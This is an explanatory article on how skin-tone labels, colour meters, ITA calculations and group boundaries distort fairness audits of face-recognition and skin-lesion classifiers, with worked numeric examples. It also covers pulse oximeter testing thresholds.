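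Pooling ratings from all the countries brought the median within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

Being within one tone is a loose standard at some points on the Monk scale. The fifth and sixth swatches differ by 23 units of lightness, more than half the range that Cook and colleagues measured on real skin. Annotators from one country can also agree almost perfectly with each other while rating everybody lighter than annotators from another country would.

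### What annotators respond to besides skin

Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States, most of them White, to mark skin tone on a continuous line with reference swatches beneath it. Each annotator gave a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value, so the width of the range showed how unsure they were. The task had eight versions, combining Fitzpatrick or Monk swatches, light-to-dark or dark-to-light order, and portraits or medical photographs that did not show a whole face.

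Annotators agreed more closely with each other when they could see a face (p = 0.0015 for the lower limits of their ranges and 0.0029 for the upper limits). The choice of scale did not detectably affect agreement, and ratings averaged over annotators were fairly similar on the two scales, with R² values between 0.66 and 0.72. The order of the swatches affected how sure each annotator was (p = 0.029). Annotators tended to give narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used Fitzpatrick swatches with faceless images. The p-values indicate that these effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure the size of the effects.

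Agreement improves when annotators can see a person's face. Barrett and colleagues suggest this is because annotators can then guess the person's race and adjust their rating to fit.

#### The race of the person in the picture

Cook and colleagues could test this explanation because they had meter readings of the people in their photographs. They chose four people who identified as Black and four who identified as White, covering the lightest and darkest skin available in each group, and used one photograph of each person from each of three cameras. Then 1,523 volunteers each rated one photograph of each person. Half used the Monk scale and half the team's own Colorimetric Skin Tone scale.

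At the same measured lightness, raters placed White people 2.1 steps lighter than Black people on the Monk scale and 2.2 steps lighter on the colorimetric scale. It would take a real difference of 17.6 units of lightness to shift Monk ratings that much, and 13.3 units to do so on the colorimetric scale. Every photograph of a White person had an average Monk rating below 5, and every photograph of a Black person had one above 5. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed the pattern. The rater's own race had a much smaller effect, with White raters choosing tones about 0.3 of a Monk step darker than Black raters did.

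White volunteers also rated themselves about 1.2 steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black volunteers whose skin measured the same.

The exact size of the effect on photographs is uncertain. The comparison uses only eight faces, regardless of how many people rate them, and only two pairs closely match a Black and a White person on measured lightness. The statistical model also has to separate race from lightness, hue, colour intensity and gender, which is difficult with so few faces. The direction of the effect is more certain because Cook and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the perceived race of a grey-scale face changed how light it looked.

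This result challenges the advice to recruit a diverse pool of annotators. Diversity can average out errors that differ between annotators, such as those in India and the United States, but not an error that everyone shares. Cook and colleagues found a shared error with about 250 raters per photograph on each scale. Schumann and colleagues would not have seen it, because they compared their annotators with Monk, who was also looking at faces. They might not count it as an error either, because they wanted labels that reflect how other people perceive someone, which includes perceived race. A shift of two steps out of ten is a serious error for an auditor who wants to measure pigmentation.

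Although raters in this experiment were bad at discounting race, they corrected well for differences between cameras. One camera made faces 21.7 units darker on average than another, but Monk ratings changed by only 0.28 of a step, equivalent to 2.4 units.

### Reading the colour from the pixels

Software has the opposite strengths. It need not know anything about race, but it takes the camera's colours at face value.

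Howard and colleagues had many photographs of their 345 volunteers, all taken at the same facility under ordinary office lighting, but with different cameras and over a period of up to five years. They averaged the lightness of the skin pixels in each photograph and found that it correlated with the meter reading at only 0.45. The lightest and darkest photographs of the same person differed by 38 or 39 units on average, which is almost the whole range of human skin lightness that the Maryland team has measured. The average Black and average White volunteers differed by 13 units in these photographs.

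Using photographs from one day and adjusting for each camera's average raised the correlation to 0.78. It reached 0.92 with a single camera and a neutral grey background to correct against, but few auditors have photographs like that. The same team also simulated face-matching scores that depended on lightness, age and gender but not on race. When they analysed these scores using lightness values from the poorly controlled photographs, race usually appeared to be a cause and lightness did not.

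### Two meters, two answers

A colour meter seems the obvious alternative to self-reports and annotators. Howard and Cook both treat its readings as the ground truth for judging people's ratings. Meters give repeatable readings, supply their own light, and aren't affected by beliefs about the person being measured.

Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, tested two colour meters on the same 52 volunteers. Experimenters at Canada's National Research Council measured each volunteer's forehead twice with a Delfin SkinColorCatch, which costs about $8,500, and twice with a Nix Spectro 2, which costs about $1,500. They calibrated both devices daily. They also worked with each volunteer to pick the closest of 138 swatches in a Pantone skin guide, and converted that swatch to an ITA value.

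Both meters were highly repeatable. The intraclass correlation between the two readings was 0.989 for the Delfin and 0.966 for the Nix. The meters also agreed well on who was lighter than whom, with a correlation of 0.91 between their ITA values. But the Nix gave every volunteer a lower (darker) ITA, by 35.7 degrees on average, which is more than the combined width of the "light" and "intermediate" bands.

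In the most extreme case, a volunteer who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type had an ITA of −32° on the Nix, which falls in the "dark" band.

#### What repeatability and correlation leave out

Suppose $x$ is one meter's reading for a person and $y$ is the other's. A simple way to relate them is

$$y = a + bx + \epsilon$$

where $a$ is a constant offset, $b$ is a stretch or squeeze of the scale, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Repeatability cannot reveal a constant offset, because both readings contain it, as with the sawn-off ruler. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and any upward-sloping line will do. For the two meters to agree, $a$ must also be 0 and $b$ must be 1.

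Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues fitted this line to their data and got

$$\text{ITA}_{\text{Nix}} = -31.3 + 0.71 \times \text{ITA}_{\text{Delfin}}$$

Someone who measures 33.7° on the Delfin ("intermediate") should therefore measure about −7.4° on the Nix ("brown"). Because $b$ is less than 1, the meters' readings differ more for light skin than for dark skin. The average difference was 42.4° for people with lighter skin and 29.5° for people with darker skin.

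The ITA formula magnifies such disagreements, just as it magnifies the effect of dim light. For the face at 33.7° in the earlier lighting example, a meter that read the lightness 10 units lower would give an angle of 0°. The two meters' angles differed greatly even though their lightness readings correlated at 0.98.

The veterans' annotators in San Francisco had a similar problem, in that their agreement was excellent on order but poor on labels. The raters in Cook's photograph experiment were consistent with each other, with intraclass correlations above 0.8, but they shared an error that only an outside measurement could expose.

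#### Which meter is right

A laboratory could use the fitted line to convert one meter's ITA values roughly into the other's, but it would not learn which meter was correct. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also cast doubt on the Nix. In one, it read darker than an industry-standard device, and in the other, its readings for two visibly light-skinned people converted to dark skin tones. This evidence makes the Nix more likely to be the inaccurate meter, but it does not prove the Delfin right. The Canadian team had only one unit of each meter, so a fault in its Nix could have contributed to the difference, and it did not include a laboratory-grade instrument.

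Conversion would not work at all for some measurements. The two meters' readings of redness (a*) correlated at only 0.36, so an auditor who wanted hue angles could not use any formula of this kind to recover one device's values from the other's.

The studies by Howard, Cook and their colleagues used a third make of meter, the Cortex DSM III, and the team checked that its readings matched published ones. An offset in that meter would not change their main findings, because shifting every reading by the same amount affects neither a correlation nor the comparison between Black and White people of equal lightness. It would affect the claim that Monk's lighter swatches are too light for real skin, which depends on accurate absolute readings.

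### Who counts as very dark

Some purposes depend on absolute skin-tone values. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin and so delay their treatment. Regulators therefore want manufacturers to test it on people with a full range of skin tones.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft with non-binding recommendations that people often describe as a rule. According to Medical Brief, the draft raises the number of participants in a test from 10 to 150. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues report that it recommends that at least 12.5% of participants have very dark skin, defined as an ITA below −50°. The FDA also recommends rating participants on the Monk scale, so that each test has both a subjective and an objective measure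 of skin colour.

The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The international standard for pulse oximeters has already been revised. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues describe its third edition, ISO 80601-2-61:2026, as including a method for characterising skin tone and an expectation that manufacturers enrol a balanced range of participants.

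The 52 Canadian volunteers show how the −50° line works in practice, although they were not in an oximeter test. For the group to reach 12.5%, seven of them would have to fall below the line.

| Method | Average ITA | People above 55° | People below −50° | Share below −50° | Reaches 12.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delfin | 15.0° | 1 | 2 | 3.8% | No |
| Nix | −20.7° | 0 | 9 | 17.3% | Yes |
| Pantone guide | 25.7° | 17 | 3 | 5.8% | No |

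The same group of people passes with one meter and fails with the other. By the fitted line, −50° on the Nix corresponds to about −26° on the Delfin, which is "brown" rather than "dark". Since the Nix read darker for everyone, the two people below −50° on the Delfin must be among the nine below it on the Nix, and the other seven qualify as very dark only on the Nix, the cheaper device. In a test with 150 participants, 19 would have to be below −50°. A manufacturer could fill most of those places with people whom another meter would put well above that threshold, and never test the oximeter on many of the patients for whom the FDA set it.

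## How labelling errors shrink, exaggerate or reverse a gap

When a person's skin-tone label is wrong, the audit counts their result in the wrong group. If a face classifier fails on a dark-skinned woman whom the annotators labelled light, her failure counts towards the light group's error rate. How much this matters depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the labelling errors are related to the model's errors.

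### When the mistakes are unrelated

Take an audit with two groups. The model's true error rate is $e_D$ for people with dark skin and $e_L$ for people with light skin. Let PPV be the share of "dark" labels that are correct and NPV the share of "light" labels that are correct. (The abbreviations come from medical testing, where they stand for positive and negative predictive value.)

Now assume that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Among people with dark skin, the model does equally well on those with the right label and those with the wrong one, and the same goes for people with light skin. Each labelled group is then a simple mixture:

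$$\text{error of the "dark" group} = \text{PPV} \cdot e_D + (1 - \text{PPV}) \cdot e_L$$

$$\text{error of the "light" group} = (1 - \text{NPV}) \cdot e_D + \text{NPV} \cdot e_L$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1) \times (e_D - e_L)$$

Perfect labels make the factor 1, and labels assigned by coin toss make it 0. Values in between shrink the gap. The gap changes sign only if PPV and NPV add up to less than 1, in which case swapping the labels would improve them.

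Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) have dark skin. The labels are 90% sensitive and 90% specific, so 45 of those 50 people get the label "dark" and 855 of the other 950 get the label "light".

| | Labelled dark | Labelled light |
|---|---|---|
| People with dark skin | 45 | 5 |
| People with light skin | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 140 | 860 |
| Share of labels correct | 32.1% | 99.4% |

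The factor is 0.321 + 0.994 − 1, or about 0.316. If the model errs on 15% of people with dark skin and 5% of people with light skin, the true gap is 10 points, but the audit finds error rates of 8.2% and 5.1%, a gap of about 3.2 points.

Two-thirds of the gap has disappeared even though the labels are 90% accurate. Dark skin is rare in the test set, so even a small share of the light-skinned majority, mislabelled as dark, outnumbers the people who belong in the "dark" group. With the same model and annotators, a test set that was half dark-skinned would show a gap of 8 points.

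For the same reason, specificity matters more than sensitivity in this example. Raising the sensitivity to 100% brings the observed gap to only 3.4 points, while raising the specificity to 99% brings it to 8.2. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a study of vaccine effectiveness, reports an equivalent result for vaccination records, where specificity matters most when few people are vaccinated. An auditor with a small budget could therefore ask an expert to recheck only the 140 "dark" labels, and correcting those would bring the observed gap to 9.9 points.

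*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same factor to train fair models rather than audit them. It writes the factor as $1 - \alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. A developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points, and has labels like those in the example, would need to hold the measured gap to about 1.6 points. An auditor can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor, if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

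#### More than two groups

With three or more groups, label errors can create a gap even under this assumption. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive the general form:

$$\tilde{\beta}_j = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_j} \sum_k n_{k \to j} \, \beta_k$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the true average for group $k$, $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of people from group $k$ labelled $j$, and $\tilde{n}_j$ is the total number with that label. Suppose a model errs on 5% of light-skinned people, 5% of medium-skinned people and 15% of dark-skinned people. If a fifth of the people labelled medium actually have dark skin, the "medium" group has an error rate of 7%. If the "light" labels are all correct, the audit reports a 2-point gap between light and medium skin where none exists.

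Xin and colleagues also show that labelling errors cannot increase the overall spread between groups, at least to a good approximation in large samples, if they move as many people from the first group to the second as from the second to the first in every pair of groups. Skin-tone labels may not meet this condition. For instance, pixel-based labels from a dimly lit collection will mostly err in one direction.

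### When the mistakes are related

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades because they often have to rely on faulty records of who smoked or took a drug. They call errors non-differential if they are unrelated to the outcome and differential if they are related to it. Non-differential errors usually pull a result towards no effect, according to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from the European Union's food safety agency, EFSA.

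A gap found with bad labels is sure to be at least as large in reality only if the labelling mistakes are non-differential, meaning unrelated to the model's errors. Such mistakes are less common than they seem. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* notes that dividing a continuous measurement into categories can turn purely random error into differential error. With skin tone, random noise mostly mislabels people near the boundary. If a model gets gradually worse as skin gets darker, the light-skinned people mislabelled as dark tend to be those on whom it already does worse than on other light-skinned people.

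The relation does little harm in this case, though other relations do far more. Suppose skin tone follows a bell curve, the model's error rate rises in a straight line with darkness, and the auditor splits people at the median. If the measurement correlates with true skin tone at 0.9, the formula predicts an observed gap 71% of the true size, but the observed gap is 90% of it.

#### Guessing race from an address

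American companies that offer credit cards or car loans must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they are not allowed to require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, and they used one such estimate to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics later found that the method tended to overstate racial gaps, and the simple formula could not explain why.

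*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how labelling errors can exaggerate a gap, using two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who does not know anyone's group labels everyone in each neighbourhood as a member of its majority group. Everyone labelled advantaged has a loan and nobody labelled disadvantaged does, so the auditor measures a gap of 100 points.

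In this example 70% of the labels in each group are correct, so the simple formula would give a factor of 0.4 and a gap of 16 points. The formula fails here because the address determines both the label and the loan, so the disadvantaged people with the wrong label are exactly those who got loans.

In Chen and colleagues' second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. Because more of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood, their overall approval rate is 10 points lower, but the measured gap is 46 points.

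Chen and colleagues also tested the method on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. Labels based on the racial make-up of each census tract exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the exaggeration grew as the cut-off for assigning a label rose. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% certainty also increased the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63%. A lower cut-off does not solve the problem, since they found that it did better only because two opposite biases happened to offset each other.

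They proposed counting people fractionally instead, so that someone with a 70% chance of being White counts as 0.7 of a White applicant. This understated the gaps in the mortgage data.

#### Shrinking and exaggerating at once

Xin and colleagues separated the two effects. They took 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose registration records include self-reported race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. They estimated each voter's race from name and address and compared the results with those based on self-reported race.

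By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were about $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. To isolate the effect of mixing racial groups under the estimated labels, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported race, then grouped voters by estimated race. The gap fell to $1.71, the same figure the mixture formula gives. The average premium for people labelled Black is $2.08 above the true White average because more than a fifth of them are White, and the average for people labelled White is $0.37 above it because about a tenth of them are Black.

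But the gap was $3.42 with the real premiums and the estimated labels, probably because the address again affects both the label and the premium. A Black voter in a mostly White ZIP code is more likely to be labelled "White", and if premiums there are low, the mistake removes a low premium from the Black average. The estimated labels still exaggerated the gap after adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, giving $2.27 instead of $1.74.

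The set-up makes this effect unusually strong because, within an age group and gender, premiums differ only by ZIP code, which also helps determine the label. Individual premiums would depend on many other things. Still, an auditor with only the estimated labels could not know that $3.42 was too high. Later work by Kallus and others, which Xin and colleagues cite, shows that such labels generally give only a range for the true gap, not a single value.

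#### Bad light as the common cause

In a vision audit, lighting can have the same effect as the address. Suppose that one photograph in ten of the same 1,000 people is badly lit, in both groups. The model errs on 5% of well-lit faces and 25% of badly lit ones, regardless of skin tone, so both groups have a true error rate of 7% and the true gap is zero. The auditor computes skin-tone labels from the pixels, which gives correct labels in good light but labels every badly lit person "dark".

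The "dark" group then has 145 people, of whom 95 are light-skinned people in bad light. Its error rate is 18.8%, compared with 5% for the "light" group. The audit therefore reports a gap of 13.8 points, even though the model treats light-skinned and dark-skinned people identically.

Correcting the gap with the simple formula increases the error. In this example PPV is 0.345 and NPV is 1, so the formula divides the 13.8-point gap by 0.345 and gives 40 points.

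A small change makes the audit get the direction of the gap wrong. If the model errs on only 3% of well-lit dark-skinned people and everything else stays the same, its error rate is 1.8 points lower for dark-skinned people, but the audit reports that it is 13.2 points higher.

Glare can hide a real problem in the same way. Suppose half of the 1,000 people have dark skin, and one photograph in ten in each group is so overexposed that the person is labelled "light". The model errs on 40% of the people in overexposed photographs. In the other photographs, it errs on 8% of dark-skinned people and 4% of light-skinned people. Its true error rates are therefore 11.2% for dark skin and 7.6% for light skin. Although 95% of its labels are correct, the audit finds error rates of 8.0% for the "dark" group and 10.5% for the "light" group, and so reports that the model works better on dark skin.

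Although the numbers are invented, the mechanism is common. In the earlier ITA example, losing about 28% of the light was enough to move the face across the usual line between lighter and darker skin. Auditors seldom allow for changes in lighting. Alipour and colleagues list 54 studies that measured skin type, and by their count only nine did so.

### One skin-cancer classifier, three patterns

*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can affect a real audit. It uses ISIC18, a common benchmark for skin-cancer software, which has 10,015 pictures from Austria and Australia taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that doctors hold against the skin. Each picture is labelled with one of seven diagnoses, but not with the patient's skin tone. Earlier fairness studies had therefore estimated ITA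 from the healthy skin around the lesion, and their estimates of how many patients were dark-skinned differed widely. One study reported 43.2% of the images as darker and 63.8% as lighter, a total of 107%.

Kalb and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on the seven diagnoses and kept about 29% of the images for testing. They repeated this three times with different random splits. They sorted the test images into six skin types, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest, with an ITA of 10° or less), using three ways of estimating ITA. For each type they computed the balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers for each diagnosis averaged over all the diagnoses. This prevents ordinary moles, which make up two-thirds of the collection, from dominating the result.

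| Method | How it obtains the ITA | Balanced accuracy by type |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | A neural network outlines healthy skin, and the median L* and b* give the angle | Falls from type 1 to type 4 |
| Patches with arctan | The lightest of eight small patches near the edge of the picture gives the angle | Lower for types 1 and 6 than for types 2 to 5 |
| Patches with arctan2 | Same patches, with a different formula for the angle | Lowest for type 1, and generally higher for darker types |

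All three patterns come from the same predictions. An auditor using the first method would report that the classifier gets worse as skin gets darker. One using the second would report that it does worse on both the lightest and the darkest skin, and one using the third would report that it does worst on the lightest.

#### A fault in the angle

The second and third methods differ in only one function. The usual ITA formula, the arctangent of (L* − 50)/b*, works as long as b* is positive (yellowish). Skin does not normally look blue, but the light, the dermatoscope or the camera can push b* slightly below zero.

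Take a bright patch with L* = 70 and b* = −2:

$$\frac{70 - 50}{-2} = -10, \qquad \arctan(-10) = -84^\circ$$

An angle of −84° means extremely dark skin. A very dark patch with L* = 30 and b* = 2 also gives a ratio of −10, because dividing 20 by −2 is the same as dividing −20 by 2. The ordinary arctangent uses only this ratio, so it gives the same angle for both patches.

Most programming languages also have an arctan2 function, which takes the two numbers separately and uses their signs. It gives the bright patch an angle of 96° and the dark one −84°. The choice of function matters most for the palest skin. If b* changes from 2 to −2 while L* stays at 70, arctan2 moves the angle from 84° to 96°, which is "very light" in both cases. With arctan, the angle jumps from 84° to −84°, at the opposite end of the scale.

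In ISIC18, about 21.6% of the images, or more than 2,100, were labelled skin type 1 with arctan2 and a darker type with arctan. The segmentation method assigned type 2 to most of the images that the original patch method labelled type 6.

#### Dark photographs of light skin

Even with the angle calculated correctly, the audit is still unreliable. Both the segmentation method and the corrected patch method put about 99% of the images above an ITA of 28°. Only eight of the 10,015 images were at or below 28° on both methods. Kalb and colleagues reviewed these eight with a dermatologist, who thought the photographs were dark but probably showed skin of Fitzpatrick type III or lighter. Other images were rated dark only by the corrected patch method, probably because all eight of its patches had landed on the lesion instead of the skin around it. Some of the images that the segmentation method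 rated darkest showed hair, an ear or a tongue.

So ISIC18 probably contains no patients with skin of types IV to VI, and none of the three patterns shows how the classifier would perform on them. The differences between the "types" must come from something else, such as lighting, the camera, the part of the body or the mix of diagnoses. Some may also be chance, since the darker types contain few images under some methods.

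Some evidence suggests that the mix of diagnoses matters. In a second experiment, Kalb and colleagues trained only on images with an ITA above 41° and tested on the rest. Balanced accuracy varied with the method used to estimate ITA, apparently because each method put different lesions in the test set.

### Better estimates, and giving up on them

A better way of reading the pixels might solve this. In *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) tested several methods on 10,000 computer-generated pictures of skin under 18 lighting conditions. They knew exactly how much melanin the simulated skin contained.

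The best method left out the lesion and took the median colour of the remaining skin. With this method, melanin explained 50% of the variation in ITA, and melanin and lighting condition together explained 72%. For the patch method, the figures were 39% and 70%, even after calibration. The paper's abstract describes the better methods as "lighting-invariant", which seems too strong because lighting accounts for more than a fifth of the variation even with the best method. The test also favoured the best method, because the team gave it the exact outline of every lesion. In real pictures, software has to find the outline, and Kalb and colleagues found that this can fail.

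A neural network trained on the same synthetic pictures identified the Fitzpatrick type with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 29% for the best ITA methods. Benčević and colleagues caution that nobody has checked whether it works on real photographs.

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, were building a melanoma classifier from the same 10,015 pictures, known as HAM10000, and planned to use ITA to report its accuracy by skin tone on a test set of 342. When they looked at the images in the "dark" group, many were dark because of shadows, hair, the pigment of the lesion or faults in the picture. They published the failed attempt but left out the accuracy figures, which would have looked normal to readers.

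They used two other tests instead. In the first, they cut out each lesion, painted a new skin tone around it and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Nobody has to estimate the skin tone, because the tester chose it. But the test only shows how the model reacts to the background colour, and the lesions themselves may look different on dark skin.

The second test used 100 pictures of darker-skinned patients from a larger archive. The accuracy of Attia and Mukherjee's ordinary baseline classifier fell from 84.8% to 64.0%. They then removed 37 pictures whose features differed too much from those in the training data, and accuracy on the remaining 63 was 81.0%. They argue that it is unfair to judge a model on images unlike any it was trained on. Unfamiliar images may explain the errors, but the patients in them still get wrong answers. If dark skin is part of what makes a picture unfamiliar,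 the filter removes some of the gap the test was meant to find. The unfiltered drop is also hard to interpret, because the larger archive draws on more clinics and skin tone may not be the only difference.

Other researchers still rely on ITA from such pictures. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, object to sorting people into a few types. They keep the whole range of ITA values in each picture and, during training, give more weight to pictures with rare tones. This avoids arbitrary boundaries but doesn't correct for lighting. In a collection with hardly any dark-skinned patients, some of the "rare tones" are likely to be shadows, and the method would then give more weight to badly lit pictures.

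### When the correct answers depend on skin tone

The mistakes so far have been about which group a person belongs to. An audit also needs the correct answer for each picture, and that can depend on skin tone too.

In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a collection of 3,230 photographs of skin disease annotated with the clinical signs visible in each. Developers use it to train models that explain a diagnosis by naming signs such as redness or scaling. From the pictures left after removing near-duplicates, Li and colleagues used 1,176 of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI). They compared pictures of the same disease so that differences in who gets which disease would not affect the result.

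The odds that annotators recorded erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If they marked redness in half the light-skinned pictures of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skinned ones. The odds ratio was 6.2 for darkened patches (hyperpigmentation) and 4.5 for lightened patches (hypopigmentation). Papules and scaling, which an annotator can recognise without judging colour, showed no clear difference. The results were similar with a second, independent set of Fitzpatrick labels.

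Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet, so annotators probably missed some of it. Some of the difference in pigment may be real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin. Li and colleagues tried to test this using dermatologist-checked captions of the same photographs, but only 109 pictures were usable and the result was inconclusive. The dermatologists also worked from the photographs, so they could have missed the same redness.

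A model trained on the notes learned the pattern, although it was not given the patients' skin type. On pictures that were not in its training data, the odds ratio for redness was 0.25.

An audit that treats such notes as the truth can score a worse model above a better one. If 100 photographs of dark skin all show redness but the annotators marked only 40, a model that reproduces their notes exactly scores 100% while missing 60 cases. A model that finds the redness in every photograph scores 40%, and the audit will probably report that this model has a large gap against dark skin.

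Software for finding label errors did not help much. Li and colleagues tested three such methods on pictures whose notes recorded no redness but whose captions might mention it. They scored each method by how often it ranked a picture with such a mention above one without, with 50% expected from guessing. A crude baseline that used only how common redness was in each disease scored 72%. The three methods, which all depend on a model trained on the faulty notes, scored 48%, 63% and 65%. The comparison may favour the baseline, since the dermatologists also proposed diagnoses and might have mentioned redness because they expected it.

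One of the methods also tended to flag the wrong notes. On dark skin, it flagged notes recording redness as present about three to four times as often as it did on light skin, and notes recording redness as absent only about half as often. Anyone who accepted its suggestions would delete more of the redness recorded on dark skin and restore less of the redness that the annotators had missed.

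## How the number of groups and their boundaries change the gap

Even when every label in an audit is correct, the auditor must decide how many groups to form and where to put the boundaries between them. Too few groups can hide people whom the system serves badly, and too many can produce large gaps by chance.

### Merging groups

Suppose a face classifier errs on 5% of people with Monk tones 1 to 8 and on 20% of people with tones 9 and 10, and the test set has equal numbers of people with each tone. An auditor who splits the scale in half puts tones 6 to 10 in the darker group. Three of those tones have an error rate of 5% and two have a rate of 20%, so the group's rate is 11%.

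| Groups | Error rates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two (1–5, 6–10) | 5%, 11% | 6 |
| Three (1–3, 4–7, 8–10) | 5%, 5%, 15% | 10 |
| Ten (one per tone) | 5% for tones 1–8, 20% for tones 9 and 10 | 15 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. The error rate of a merged group is an average of the rates of its parts, so merging can shrink the true gap between the best-served and worst-served groups but never widen it. (A single AI safety score that averages over several kinds of harm can hide a weak spot in the same way.)

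The average also depends on who is in the test set. If tones 9 and 10 made up only 5% of the darker group, the classifier would still fail 20% of the people with those tones, but the group's error rate would be 5.75% and the two-group gap would be 0.75 points.

### Moving the boundary

Even with only two groups, the gap for this classifier depends heavily on where the auditor puts the boundary. The gap is 3.3 points with the boundary after tone 1, 7.5 after tone 6, and the full 15 after tone 8.

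Published boundaries vary a lot. Cabanas and colleagues sorted faces into three groups and called everyone with an ITA below 30° "dark". The standard six bands, which *True to Tone?* (2026) uses to check the skin colour of computer-generated people, reserve the darkest class for ITAs below −30°. Someone with an ITA of 20° is in the darkest group under the first scheme and the third-darkest under the second.

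*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) analyses the same human answers to a face recognition task twice, once with three Fitzpatrick groups and once with two. With three groups, the odds of a correct identification were 0.92 times as high for one group as for the reference group, and 0.70 times as high for the other. With two groups, the odds ratio was 0.67, so the coarser scheme gave the larger disparity.

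That can happen when one scheme's groups can't be formed by merging the other's. Under the usual splits, types III and IV share a group in the three-way scheme but fall on opposite sides of the two-way boundary. If people did well on type III and badly on type IV, the two results would offset each other in the three-way scheme but widen the gap in the two-way scheme.

Cancer researchers have the same problem when they choose a cut-point to divide patients into "high" and "low" on a blood or tissue marker. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that results can vary with the cut-point. A split at the median, or at another percentile fixed in advance, introduces no bias. Trying several cut-points and keeping the one with the smallest p-value makes that p-value misleading. An auditor who tries several skin-tone boundaries and reports the largest gap makes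 the same mistake.

### Splitting into more groups

Using the finest possible groups would solve the merging problem if the test set were unlimited. With a real test set, each group's measured accuracy is partly luck, and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies tends to include good luck for the top group and bad luck for the bottom one.

Suppose a model is right on exactly 90% of people of every skin tone, and an auditor tests it on 600 images. A group of $n$ images has a measured accuracy that scatters around 90% with a standard error of

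$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

For two groups of 300 images, this is 1.7 points. The scatter is close to a normal distribution, so the expected gap is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of several draws from that distribution. Factories have long used this quantity for quality control, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it in units of $\sigma$. It is 1.128 for two draws, 2.534 for six and 3.078 for ten.

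| Groups | Images per group | Standard error (points) | Expected range | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 1.73 | 1.128σ | 2.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 3.00 | 2.534σ | 7.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 3.87 | 3.078σ | 11.9 |

The true gap is zero in every row. The measured gap grows with the number of groups because each group has fewer images and there are more groups from which to pick the extremes. With ten groups, reducing the measured gap to 2 points would take about 21,000 images.

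Noise also inflates real gaps. If the auditor tested the earlier classifier, which has a true gap of 15 points, on 60 people of each tone, the ten-group audit would report a gap of about 21 points on average, and the two-group audit would report about 6.

#### Four pictures

Skin-tone audits can have much smaller groups than 60. Paxton and colleagues tested their skin-cancer classifiers on 1,980 pictures, divided by ITA into six skin types with 1,585, 223, 100, 56, 12 and 4 pictures. One of the classifiers, a ResNet, was most accurate on type 2, at 92.8%. It got one of the four type 6 pictures right, so its accuracy there was 25% and its gap was 67.8 points. Without type 6, the gap would be 9.1 points and the worst-served group would be type 1, the lightest.

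The team then retrained the networks with a standard method that gives more weight to rare skin types. ResNet now got three of the four pictures right, and its gap fell to 19 points. A second network, MobileNet, went from two right to one, and its gap rose from 50 points to 75. Anyone who judged the method by these gaps would be judging it by one or two photographs. (The collection probably contains no dark-skinned patients at all, as Kalb and colleagues found, so the four labels may be wrong as well.)

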